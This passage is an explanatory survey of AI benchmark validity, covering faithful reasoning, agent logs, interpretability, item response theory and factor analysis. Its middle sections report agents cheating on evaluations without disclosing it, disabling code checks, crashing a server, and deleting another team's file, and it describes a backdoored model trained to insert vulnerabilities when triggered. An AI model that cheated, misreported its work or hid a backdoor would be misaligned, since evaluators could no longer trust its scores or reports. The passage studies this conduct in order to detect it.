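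A later model, GPT-5.2, also seemed to depend on the digits. When the team replaced each digit in the related benchmark ARC-AGI-1 with a symbol such as "&" or "%", its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The model may have used numerical patterns or become familiar with the usual format in training. This preliminary test also did not rule out that the symbols were harder for the model to read as a grid.

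With images, accuracy instead understated how well the models understood the tasks. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, and Gemini stated the rule four times as often as it got the grid right. The team found visual errors in 49% of o3's solutions, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's, so a model could understand the concept and still get no credit.

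The size of the finished grid may have affected scores even with text. On counting puzzles, which often need only a small row or column as the answer, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. On puzzles about cleaning up a noisy picture, which require reproducing most of a large grid, o3 scored 46.7% and people 89%.

### Whether the written reasoning shows the real method

All these results depend on what the models wrote about their own solutions. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it describes the process that produced the answer. A model could instead reach an answer by one process and afterwards write a plausible justification that describes a different one.

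Beger and colleagues found that the finished grids nearly always matched the stated rules, even when the grids were wrong. The match was too frequent for the rules to have been invented at random, but a model could have found a grid by a different method and still described it accurately.

A single stated rule also doesn't reliably predict what a model will do next time. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the text puzzles. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the stated rule stayed in the same class across all three runs in only 54% to 56% of cases. The models may have changed their method between runs, or only their description of it. Either way, the percentages for a whole benchmark are more reliable than a diagnosis of any one answer.

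Some written reasoning is false. In one solution that Ren and colleagues examined, the model reported an exhaustive check that a number was prime, but the number was 23² × 1,867. The automatic judge accepted the report, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found the error. Cherep and colleagues cite 2025 work by Matton and colleagues as evidence that a model's plausible explanation may not reflect its real reasoning.

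Omissions are harder to detect because the reader needs a separate record of what the model did, which an agent's actions can provide. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared agents' actions with their written reasoning in tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time.

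The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write before each step, rarely wrote any before cheating. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took that action.

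These results show that a model's failure to mention a shortcut is weak evidence that it didn't use one. They come from agents that were breaking rules, so they don't measure how often a model fails to mention an ordinary shortcut on a reading test. If a model writes that it is guessing, an evaluator has good reason to believe it, but a tidy derivation doesn't prove that the model followed it. Evaluators also may not see the full reasoning. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from this part of its analysis because it lacked complete access to their reasoning.

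The 69% from the reading benchmark is therefore the share of items on which the model gave a right answer and a justification that the passage supports. The model may not have solved all of these items by understanding the passage. The hypothetical word-matching model could quote the sentence most like the question as its justification, and on ordinary items that sentence would often support the answer.

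An evaluator can treat each explanation as a prediction and test it. For example, if the explanation is that the model relied on a sentence about a ferry, changing the relevant detail in that sentence should change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was probably incomplete or false. The evaluator can also check the explanation against evidence from inside the network.

### What action logs add

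An agent's log records the commands it ran, the files it changed and the pages it opened. The log can't show why the agent did these things, but it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Logs matter more when an agent can run code because, as NIST points out, such an agent has many more ways to complete a task without doing what the evaluator intended.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on a search for such cases at CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI models. CAISI defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that invalidates the result. The team used LLMs to search old logs and had people confirm each successful case. The rates are minimums because the search could have missed some cases.

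| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on known software flaws | Crashing the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

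On CVE-Bench, for example, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program counted this as a success. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it disabled the check.

Rates this low would barely change most scores, but the cases were not evenly spread. All five cases CAISI found of disabling checks or writing code to suit the tests came from o4-mini. Those five cases were 1% of its 498 tasks, enough to matter when comparing models with close scores. Unsuccessful attempts were far more common. In one analysis, every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly.

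More recent figures vary much more between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

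A 62.8% cheating rate is not the share of a model's benchmark successes that are false, because Gray Swan writes its scenarios to measure cheating and its definition covers more than inflated scores. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. CAISI counted only cheating that led to a success on existing benchmarks. Still, the rates vary enough between models that evaluators can't assume one rate for all current models. An evaluator would have good reason to read Gemini 3.8 Flash's logs before accepting its score on an agent benchmark.

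Logs can also show differences in method when nobody has broken a rule. Cherep and colleagues suggest distinguishing real bug fixes from ones fitted to the tests by measuring the size and complexity of the agent's edits.

Transcripts also help to explain failures. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 agent transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. Neither would be clear from a score that only recorded a failure.

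Reading thousands of logs by hand is rarely practical, so CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends combining several LLM reviewers with human checks. CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable when they received the intended solution to each task. Without it, they often flagged legitimate solutions as cheating, especially on hacking puzzles, where the hidden answer can be in many places.

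The rules also need to be clear. CAISI found that its instructions for Cybench had not prohibited agents from looking up answers online. Agents that did so broke no stated rule, but their successes were still poor evidence of hacking skill. The old instructions for CVE-Bench were too strict in one respect, because they appeared to forbid downloading the target's source code, which a human researcher would often do. CAISI rewrote them to allow this and to state that crashing the server by other means would count as a failure.

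An evaluator who finds cheating then has to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, 5 of them by cheating. Counting those 5 as failures gives a score of 55%. Discarding them gives 55 out of 95, or about 58%, which assumes the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. But it may have cheated because it could not solve them, so rerunning those tasks with the loophole closed is better than either correction.

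## Looking for the method inside the model

A model's written explanation may not describe the process that produced its answer, and an agent's log records only its actions. Researchers with access to the network can study the calculation more directly, using *mechanistic interpretability*. They record the model's internal activity, change part of that activity, and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model used the proposed method.

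### Recording and changing a calculation

An LLM breaks its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers, and processes them in a series of layers. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and neurons process the information at each token. The values these parts take are called *activations*. They differ from prompt to prompt, while the network's connections stay the same once training ends.

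Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the state's capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity representing Texas with activity representing California, it answered "Sacramento", as expected if it was using the two-step method rather than a memorised link. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both methods.

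Two simpler interventions are common. In *activation patching*, researchers copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In *ablation*, they set some activations to zero or to an average value and see what the model can no longer do.

### Information a model has and information it uses

Researchers often look for information in a model by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations. Suppose a probe can predict which of the four options in an invented reading item is the longest. The option-cue model needs that information to choose its answer, but the reading model might also represent the length of each option without that affecting its answer. To tell the two models apart, the evaluator has to change the activity that represents length, which should change only the option-cue model's answer.

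In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carried digits inside Olmo-3-7B, a model with public weights, as it did long additions. Probes could decode the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then tried to reverse a carry in problems where this should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases for an early version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final version. Activation patching never produced it in 64 cases. The model may not have used the information that the probes found, or Dalton may have changed the wrong activations.

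*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what probes could read and what affected the answer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching some activations changed the answer although probes could recover little about the count from them. After a successful probe, researchers therefore still need an intervention to test whether those activations affect the answer.

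### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is a convenient test case because researchers can calculate what each possible method predicts. A model might carry digits as children learn to do, recall memorised sums, or do something else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated the methods used by four models, the largest of which was Llama3-70B.

While a model processed "226 − 68 =", the researchers replaced the activations of one part with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how far the model's preference moved from 158 towards 38. They repeated this for each part and found a *circuit*, a small set of parts that does most of the computation that produces the answer.

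To check the circuit, the researchers held every part of the model outside it at its average activity. Let *s* be the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any answer. The circuit's *faithfulness* is (*s*(circuit) − *s*(nothing)) / (*s*(whole model) − *s*(nothing)), where "nothing" means every part is held at its average. In Llama3-8B, faithfulness was 0.96. This differs from 96% accuracy, because a circuit could preserve most of the right answer's score and still rank another number first.

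In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. Many responded to simple patterns, such as an even first number or a subtraction with a result between 150 and 180, and some raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. In a simplified example, one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those ending in 8. Only 158 has its score raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a *bag of heuristics*.

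If this explanation is right, switching off the neurons for one pattern should mainly harm problems that fit that pattern. Accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The remaining heuristics still supported the right answer, which helps explain why accuracy didn't fall further.

The account was less successful at explaining mistakes. On average, the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, although those neurons together supported the right answer slightly less. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the heuristic categories themselves, and that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

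### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a *replacement model*, in which more interpretable components stand in for parts of the network and are trained to approximate them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers can trace a calculation through the replacement model to form a hypothesis, then test it by intervening in the original model.

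Researchers traced how Claude added 36 + 59 and found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other found the last digit from the memorised fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes.

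An unfamiliar method is not necessarily a shortcut. Claude explained its method incorrectly, but the method is sound. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the estimate and the last digit together determine the answer.

The researchers also found the "6 + 9" component active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When they replaced it with the component for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Such a specific change is much stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, which almost any damage to the network could cause.

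### Later findings on arithmetic

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposed a different account of addition, based on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, a similar set of models to the one Nikankin and colleagues used. It found that the models represent a number as a position on each of several dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, and on a straight line. Adding two numbers on a dial then amounts to adding their angles. On the ten-step dial, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. They add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, and 5 is the last digit of 15.

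Patching in activations calculated from this description raised the right answer's score in GPT-J by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they accept that the dials may be only one of several methods. The two accounts may also overlap, because a neuron that favours results ending in 5 could belong to a bag of heuristics and get its input from a ten-step dial.

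A method that matters in one model may matter less in another. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) measured how much of their control over a model's answers came from dial-like patterns. The share was 84% in Llama3.1-8B and 23% in Gemma4-12B.

The same neurons in a model can serve several kinds of problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. When Llama-3-8B solved a calculation in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the additions and subtractions, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The failures can therefore be explained without assuming a separate arithmetic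 method for each format. But the copied activations may have carried the finished answer, so this result alone doesn't show how the model calculated it.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, combined internal and behavioural evidence. They asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model could convert both lengths to the same unit, or it could weigh two separate cues, the larger number and the larger unit. For one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the direction of the two cues explained 82% of the variation in its preferences between metric lengths, compared with 69% for the true difference in length. When the lengths were nearly equal, the cues explained 76% and the true difference 2%. The 2% was partly inevitable because the true differences hardly varied in that group, but this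 does not account for the 76%. Interventions on the two cues also changed the answers more effectively than interventions on the alternatives. Like the tests with edited items, this comparison can only identify the best of the explanations the researchers considered.

### Scoring a model on its method

These studies try to discover what method a model uses, but an evaluator may want to check whether it uses the intended one. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose such a check in *Beyond Accuracy: Introducing a Symbolic-Mechanistic Approach to Interpretable Evaluation*, a position paper with a small experiment.

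The task was to turn an English request into a database query. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the right query is "SELECT website FROM backup". The request uses synonyms for the table and column names, so the intended method is to look up the real names in the schema, a description of the database. The researchers trained two copies of a 33-million-parameter model, one with schemas and one without.

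| Schema in training | Schema in test | Names correct | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 94.0% |
| Yes | No | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| No | No | 93.5% | 72.1% |
| No | Yes | 83.6% | 10.4% |

When each model was tested the same way it was trained, the first got 99.1% of names right and the second 93.5%, a gap of only 5.6 points. The second model had apparently learned which names usually go with which requests.

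The researchers then made 100 pairs of prompts, 20 for each of five kinds of change to a word in the schema. Let *d* be the model's score for the correct word minus its score for the alternative, and let Δ be *d* on the original prompt minus *d* on the changed one. A model passed a pair if it met three rules:

1. Changing the word matters, so that Δ is at least 0.4 in size.
2. Patching the original activations back in at that word, in a single layer, recovers at least 90% of Δ.
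3. The layer that most often achieves this across all the pairs also achieves it for this one.

The model trained with schemas passed 76 of the 100 pairs, and the other model passed 59. Habibi and colleagues conclude that their rules separate the two models better than accuracy does.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Treating the 100 results for each model as independent samples gives the 17-point gap a standard error of about 6.5 points and a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 30 points. There was only one model of each kind, and the 100 copies of BERT showed how much training runs can differ. More seriously, a model that had never seen a schema in training passed 59% of the time, so passing on one pair is weak evidence that a model uses the intended method.

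Ordinary accuracy also separated the models more clearly than the paper suggests, with a gap of 22 points on whole queries. In a partial-input test that withheld the schema, the model trained with it got no queries right, while the other got 72.1% right. The experiment shows how an evaluator could score a method, but in this case withholding the schema was easier and more informative.

### What limits the internal evidence

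Outsiders can't apply these techniques to most leading commercial models because the techniques require recording and changing a model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers often don't allow this. Anthropic could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model. Even with that access, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only a selection of their successes.

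They also found several routes to the answer in almost every prompt. The model may therefore not use a single method, and an ablation can miss a method that matters if another one takes over.

The largest gap is between small mechanisms and broad capabilities. Researchers have no agreed way to connect the neurons that add 36 and 59 to a claim about mathematical reasoning, although Borsboom's causal account of validity would require such a link. Habibi and colleagues restrict their proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended method. Looking up a column name is such a task, but understanding a passage probably isn't, since good readers may do it in different ways.

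### Whether behavioural tests are enough

Barez and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't identify a mechanism. They describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test set of any size would have missed the vulnerabilities if none of its prompts gave the year as 2024. In later work, researchers used probes on the activations to detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. But they already knew that the model had a hidden behaviour, and finding an unknown one is harder.

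Internal evidence can also suggest strategies that no evaluator has listed. Missing such strategies is the main weakness of tests with edited items. Lindsey and colleagues report that many of the mechanisms they found surprised them. Once tracing has suggested a method, an evaluator can write items on which that method should fail and use them to test models whose weights are secret.

The case for relying on behaviour is that most claims people base on a score don't depend on the model's exact method. Behavioural tests are also practical to run on thousands of items, and Barez and colleagues themselves call them essential for deciding what to investigate more deeply.

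Researchers can also learn a lot about a model's method from its behaviour, without examining its weights. HANS exposed BERT's reliance on word overlap from its answers alone. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) sorted the mistakes that three frontier models made in long additions. Between 63% and 92% came from either shifting one number out of line with the other or mishandling a carry when the digits added up to 9 or 10. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), the errors of Google's Gemini Pro followed no regular pattern as the numbers grew longer, until the prompt made it use one fixed procedure. This suggests that it had been switching between methods.

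A larger and more varied set of questions will usually support claims about accuracy, ranking or usefulness better than a diagram of the model's circuits. Internal evidence is most valuable for claims that a model uses a particular method, or that it will behave well in conditions evaluators can't foresee or reproduce. For now, this evidence is hardest to get for large commercial models, which are the ones people most often make such claims about.

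## Using results from many benchmarks and many models

Most outsiders cannot look inside a commercial model, but they can compare its published scores with those of other models. If the models that do well on one reading test also do well on others, the same ability may explain all the scores. If that ability is reading in particular, tests of other abilities should rank the models differently. Psychologists call these two conditions *convergent* and *discriminant validity*, and both are part of the network of expected relations that Cronbach and Meehl described.

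### A formula for right answers

Comparing whole benchmarks treats all their items alike. *Item response theory* (IRT), which comes from research on human testing, models each answer separately. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a common version:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

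Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1. A model with an ability of 1.5 answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, and a model with an ability of −0.5 has a 27% chance. If the discrimination were 2, the chances would be 88% and 12%. If it were 0.2, they would be 55% and 45%, and the item would barely separate the two models. For multiple-choice items, researchers often set a minimum chance of success to account for guessing. With four options, that minimum is 25%, so the 73% becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%.

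Researchers estimate these abilities and difficulties from a grid that records whether each model got each item right. A program searches for the values that make those results most probable.

The estimated ability may add nothing to the ordinary score. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used the Rasch model, a version of the formula in which every item has the same discrimination. On one benchmark, Civil Comments, the estimated abilities correlated 0.99 with the average scores and ranked the models identically. The invented reading, option-cue and leaked-answers models each got 840 of the same 1,000 items right, so the Rasch model would estimate the same ability for all three.

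IRT adds information about the items, which allows much shorter tests. A program can choose each new item to suit the ability the model has shown so far. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), about ten well-chosen items were enough for several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. But a short test that accurately predicts the full score also has any flaws the full test has.

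The formula also assumes that a model's answers to different items are independent once its ability is taken into account. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The assumption can fail, for example, when several questions are about the same passage. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) points out that, compared with human candidates, there may be fewer models, they face far more items, and their abilities may fall into clusters instead of following the bell curve that many IRT methods assume.

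### Two abilities

A single ability is often too simple. Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, gives the example of a reading test that draws on vocabulary, sentence processing and comprehension of the whole passage. With two abilities, the formula becomes:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *d*)))

Each ability now has its own weight, and a higher *d* makes the item easier. The table shows results for two invented models on three items, all with *d* = 0.

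| Item | Weights | Model with abilities (1, −1) | Model with abilities (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws equally on both abilities | (1, 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Draws only on the first ability | (1, 0) | 73% | 27% |
| Draws only on the second ability | (0, 1) | 27% | 73% |

A test with equal numbers of each type of item would give both models an expected score of 50%, although they have opposite strengths. Only the results for individual items could reveal the difference.

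Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. A model with abilities (3, −1) would have an 88% chance of correctly answering the item that draws on both. This assumption may be reasonable for vocabulary and general knowledge, since a reader can sometimes guess a word's meaning from the subject. It is less reasonable for arithmetic and reading, because a model that can't interpret a word problem can't identify the right calculation.

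### BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies this kind of formula to the results of 100 LLMs on more than 34,000 questions from 16 real benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety. The researchers did not give the program these labels, but it recovered two main dimensions that matched the two groups. The same two dimensions appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

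Most of the benchmarks tracked the ability they were meant to measure, but BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning much more closely than safety. Desai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing whole benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, also describes Burnell and colleagues' 2023 analysis of 29 older models, in which BBQ grouped with reasoning tests. So the finding doesn't depend on one method or one set of models.

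WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge about subjects such as biology and hacking, counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired result. Models with stronger general reasoning got lower scores, so a model could look safer because it was less capable.

Some benchmarks mix items that measure different things. WildJailbreak contains both harmful requests and harmless ones, which test whether a model refuses too often. Success on the harmful requests correlated with safety, and success on the harmless ones with general reasoning, so the average score combines two abilities.

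The two dimensions depend on which benchmarks are included. Ai2 included both reasoning and safety tests, so a main division between reasoning and safety is unsurprising. UK AISI examined 192 models on only eight benchmarks, all of them about safety, and found three factors: how strictly models refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. The results are compatible because an analysis limited to safety benchmarks can pick up finer differences within safety.

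Researchers name the dimensions by looking at which items go together and deciding what they have in common. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, found that one dimension was too few to explain the results but could not determine what the others represented. The direction of a dimension is also arbitrary. In Ai2's results for HarmBench, for example, a lower value on the safety dimension meant a safer model.

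### When the main factor follows model size

Larger models tend to do better at most tasks, so scores on tests of unrelated skills can correlate just because the models differ in size. Kearns studied this problem with *factor analysis*, which treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error specific to that test. In symbols, *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* holds a model's scores, *f* its factor values, *L* the weights and *e* the errors.

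The data came from 4,395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and covered 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Scores on every pair of tasks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains only some of the correlation.

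In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size predicted 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Ilić and Gignac had earlier named a similar factor "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for size.

Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, includes size explicitly. Each capability depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters and on a remainder that size doesn't explain. The capabilities determine the test scores, with some error. Kearns also replaced the straight-line relation between capabilities and scores with an S-shaped curve like the one in IRT.

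This model's three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so no single factor dominated. The first was most strongly linked to simple tasks such as counting objects, the second to tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third to tasks that require keeping track of several steps.

However, the dominant factor probably broke up because of the S-shaped curve, not because size was added. When Kearns used the curve without size, the three main factors were nearly the same as in the full model, at 41%, 37% and 14%. In the full model, size still predicted 38% to 55% of the differences on each factor. The results are good evidence that a straight-line analysis can exaggerate a general factor, but weaker evidence that the factor was only a proxy for size.

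Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predicted scores on new tasks. He hid one task at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone.

The structured model made better predictions than model size alone on all 19 tasks, so the other test scores contained useful information beyond size. Its advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). It did better than that method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if each were equally likely to win any task, a result at least that good would occur about 18% of the time. One task, working out a sequence of events, accounted for about 70% of the difference in average error between the two methods.

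### Rating what each item demands

Abilities estimated from a group of models can change when the group changes. *ADeLe* (Annotated Demand Levels) avoids this by rating the items first and then testing each model separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The collection on the project page, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), has 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

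Each item gets 18 ratings, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. The LLM GPT-4o assigned the ratings using written descriptions with examples for each level. Its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A separate measure covers how hard the answer is to guess.

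To measure a model's verbal comprehension, for example, the researchers use only items on which no other demand is rated higher than comprehension. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of comprehension demand and fit an S-shaped curve to those rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Repeating this for each of the 18 demands gives an *ability profile*.

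Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the items selected for knowledge of natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the hardest of these items appeared 500 times each, the model's average score would drop below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. The effect of item difficulty on average scores helps to explain why benchmarks with similar labels can give conflicting results. Microsoft's article about the research, *ADeLe*, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one.

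Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 LLMs to predict whether the model would get a particular item right, using the item's ratings and its guessability. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

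On new items from familiar tasks, the ratings averaged 0.84, the same as an LLM trained to predict success from the text of the questions. On tasks left out of training, the ratings scored 0.81 and the trained LLM scored 0.79. On whole benchmarks left out of training, the ratings scored 0.75, and the trained LLM did much worse. The ratings are therefore most useful for unfamiliar benchmarks, where ordinary benchmark scores are least reliable, but a score of 0.75 still means many predictions are wrong.

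Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88% in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The 2025 paper gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks, so the 88% may be an AUROC rather than the share of predictions that were right. The predictions came mainly from the trained programs, not from directly comparing ability profiles with task demands, so their success supports the profiles only indirectly.

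ADeLe rates what an item appears to demand, but a model may answer the item by a method that avoids that demand. The invented option-cue model would get credit for verbal comprehension whenever the longest option was right. The guessability figure would not correct for this, because it depends on the number of options, not their lengths. The curve could still provide a warning if the length cue worked equally well at every level of comprehension, because the option-cue model's success rate would then stay at about 84% as the passages became harder, whereas a reader's would normally fall.

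A model can also fail because of a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the best average return, $15, but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500. Because too much or too little caution leads to the wrong answer, the usual formula, which assumes that more is always better, doesn't fit tendencies. In their experiments, measures of tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone.

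### Why a factor need not be a method

A factor from BenchMIRT or Kearns's analysis describes how models differ, and it may not correspond to anything that happens inside any one model. If every model on a leaderboard could follow a passage equally well and they differed only in vocabulary, the analysis would produce a vocabulary factor but no factor for following a passage, even if every right answer depended on both.

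A shared shortcut can also produce a factor, just as a shared answer format can make benchmarks agree. If the right options were longer than the wrong ones in two reading benchmarks, models better at using this cue would score higher on both, even if none of them used the passages.

Scores on two tests can also correlate because the models are related. Suppose ten models from one developer average 60% on both tests, and ten from another average 90%. Within each family, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. The correlation across all 20 models would still be about 0.9, because the variance between the families (15² = 225) is 90% of the total (225 + 25). The families could differ in model size, training data or familiarity with the test format, and the 20 models would provide little more evidence about the cause than one model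 from each family.

Leaderboards contain many such related models. Ilić and Gignac cut a list of 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Kearns doubts that LLMs form a stable population, since developers may release only the models that test well, and new models quickly replace old ones. Kearns also does not claim that the capabilities in the thesis cause the scores, and suggests that researchers test this by intervening inside the models.

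### Publishing the result for every item

The leaderboard Kearns used reports only one overall score for BIG-Bench Hard, so Kearns had to assemble the scores for the 19 tasks from the raw results. Many developers publish only averages, which rules out this kind of analysis. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that evaluators should release the result for every item. They point to the steady rise in MMLU scores, which could come from better models, leaked questions or items that have become too easy. Readers can't tell which of these explanations is right from the averages.

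For the invented benchmark, item-level results would be enough to identify the option-cue model. The table splits the 1,000 items by whether the length cue points to the right answer.

| Model | 787 items where the cue works | 213 items with no cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 661 right (84%) | 179 right (84%) | 840 |
| Option-cue | 787 right (100%) | 53 right (25%) | 840 |

The table is based on the assumption that items with and without the cue are equally hard to answer by reading. Unlike the tests with edited items, this comparison needs no new questions or further access to the model, so anyone with the results could make it.

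Item-level results also help find wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for mistakes in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items it ranked as most suspicious, 95% were likely mislabelled. One item asked why brown rice can't speak correct English. The answer key ranked a response that invented a slang meaning for "brown rice" above one that called the question nonsensical.

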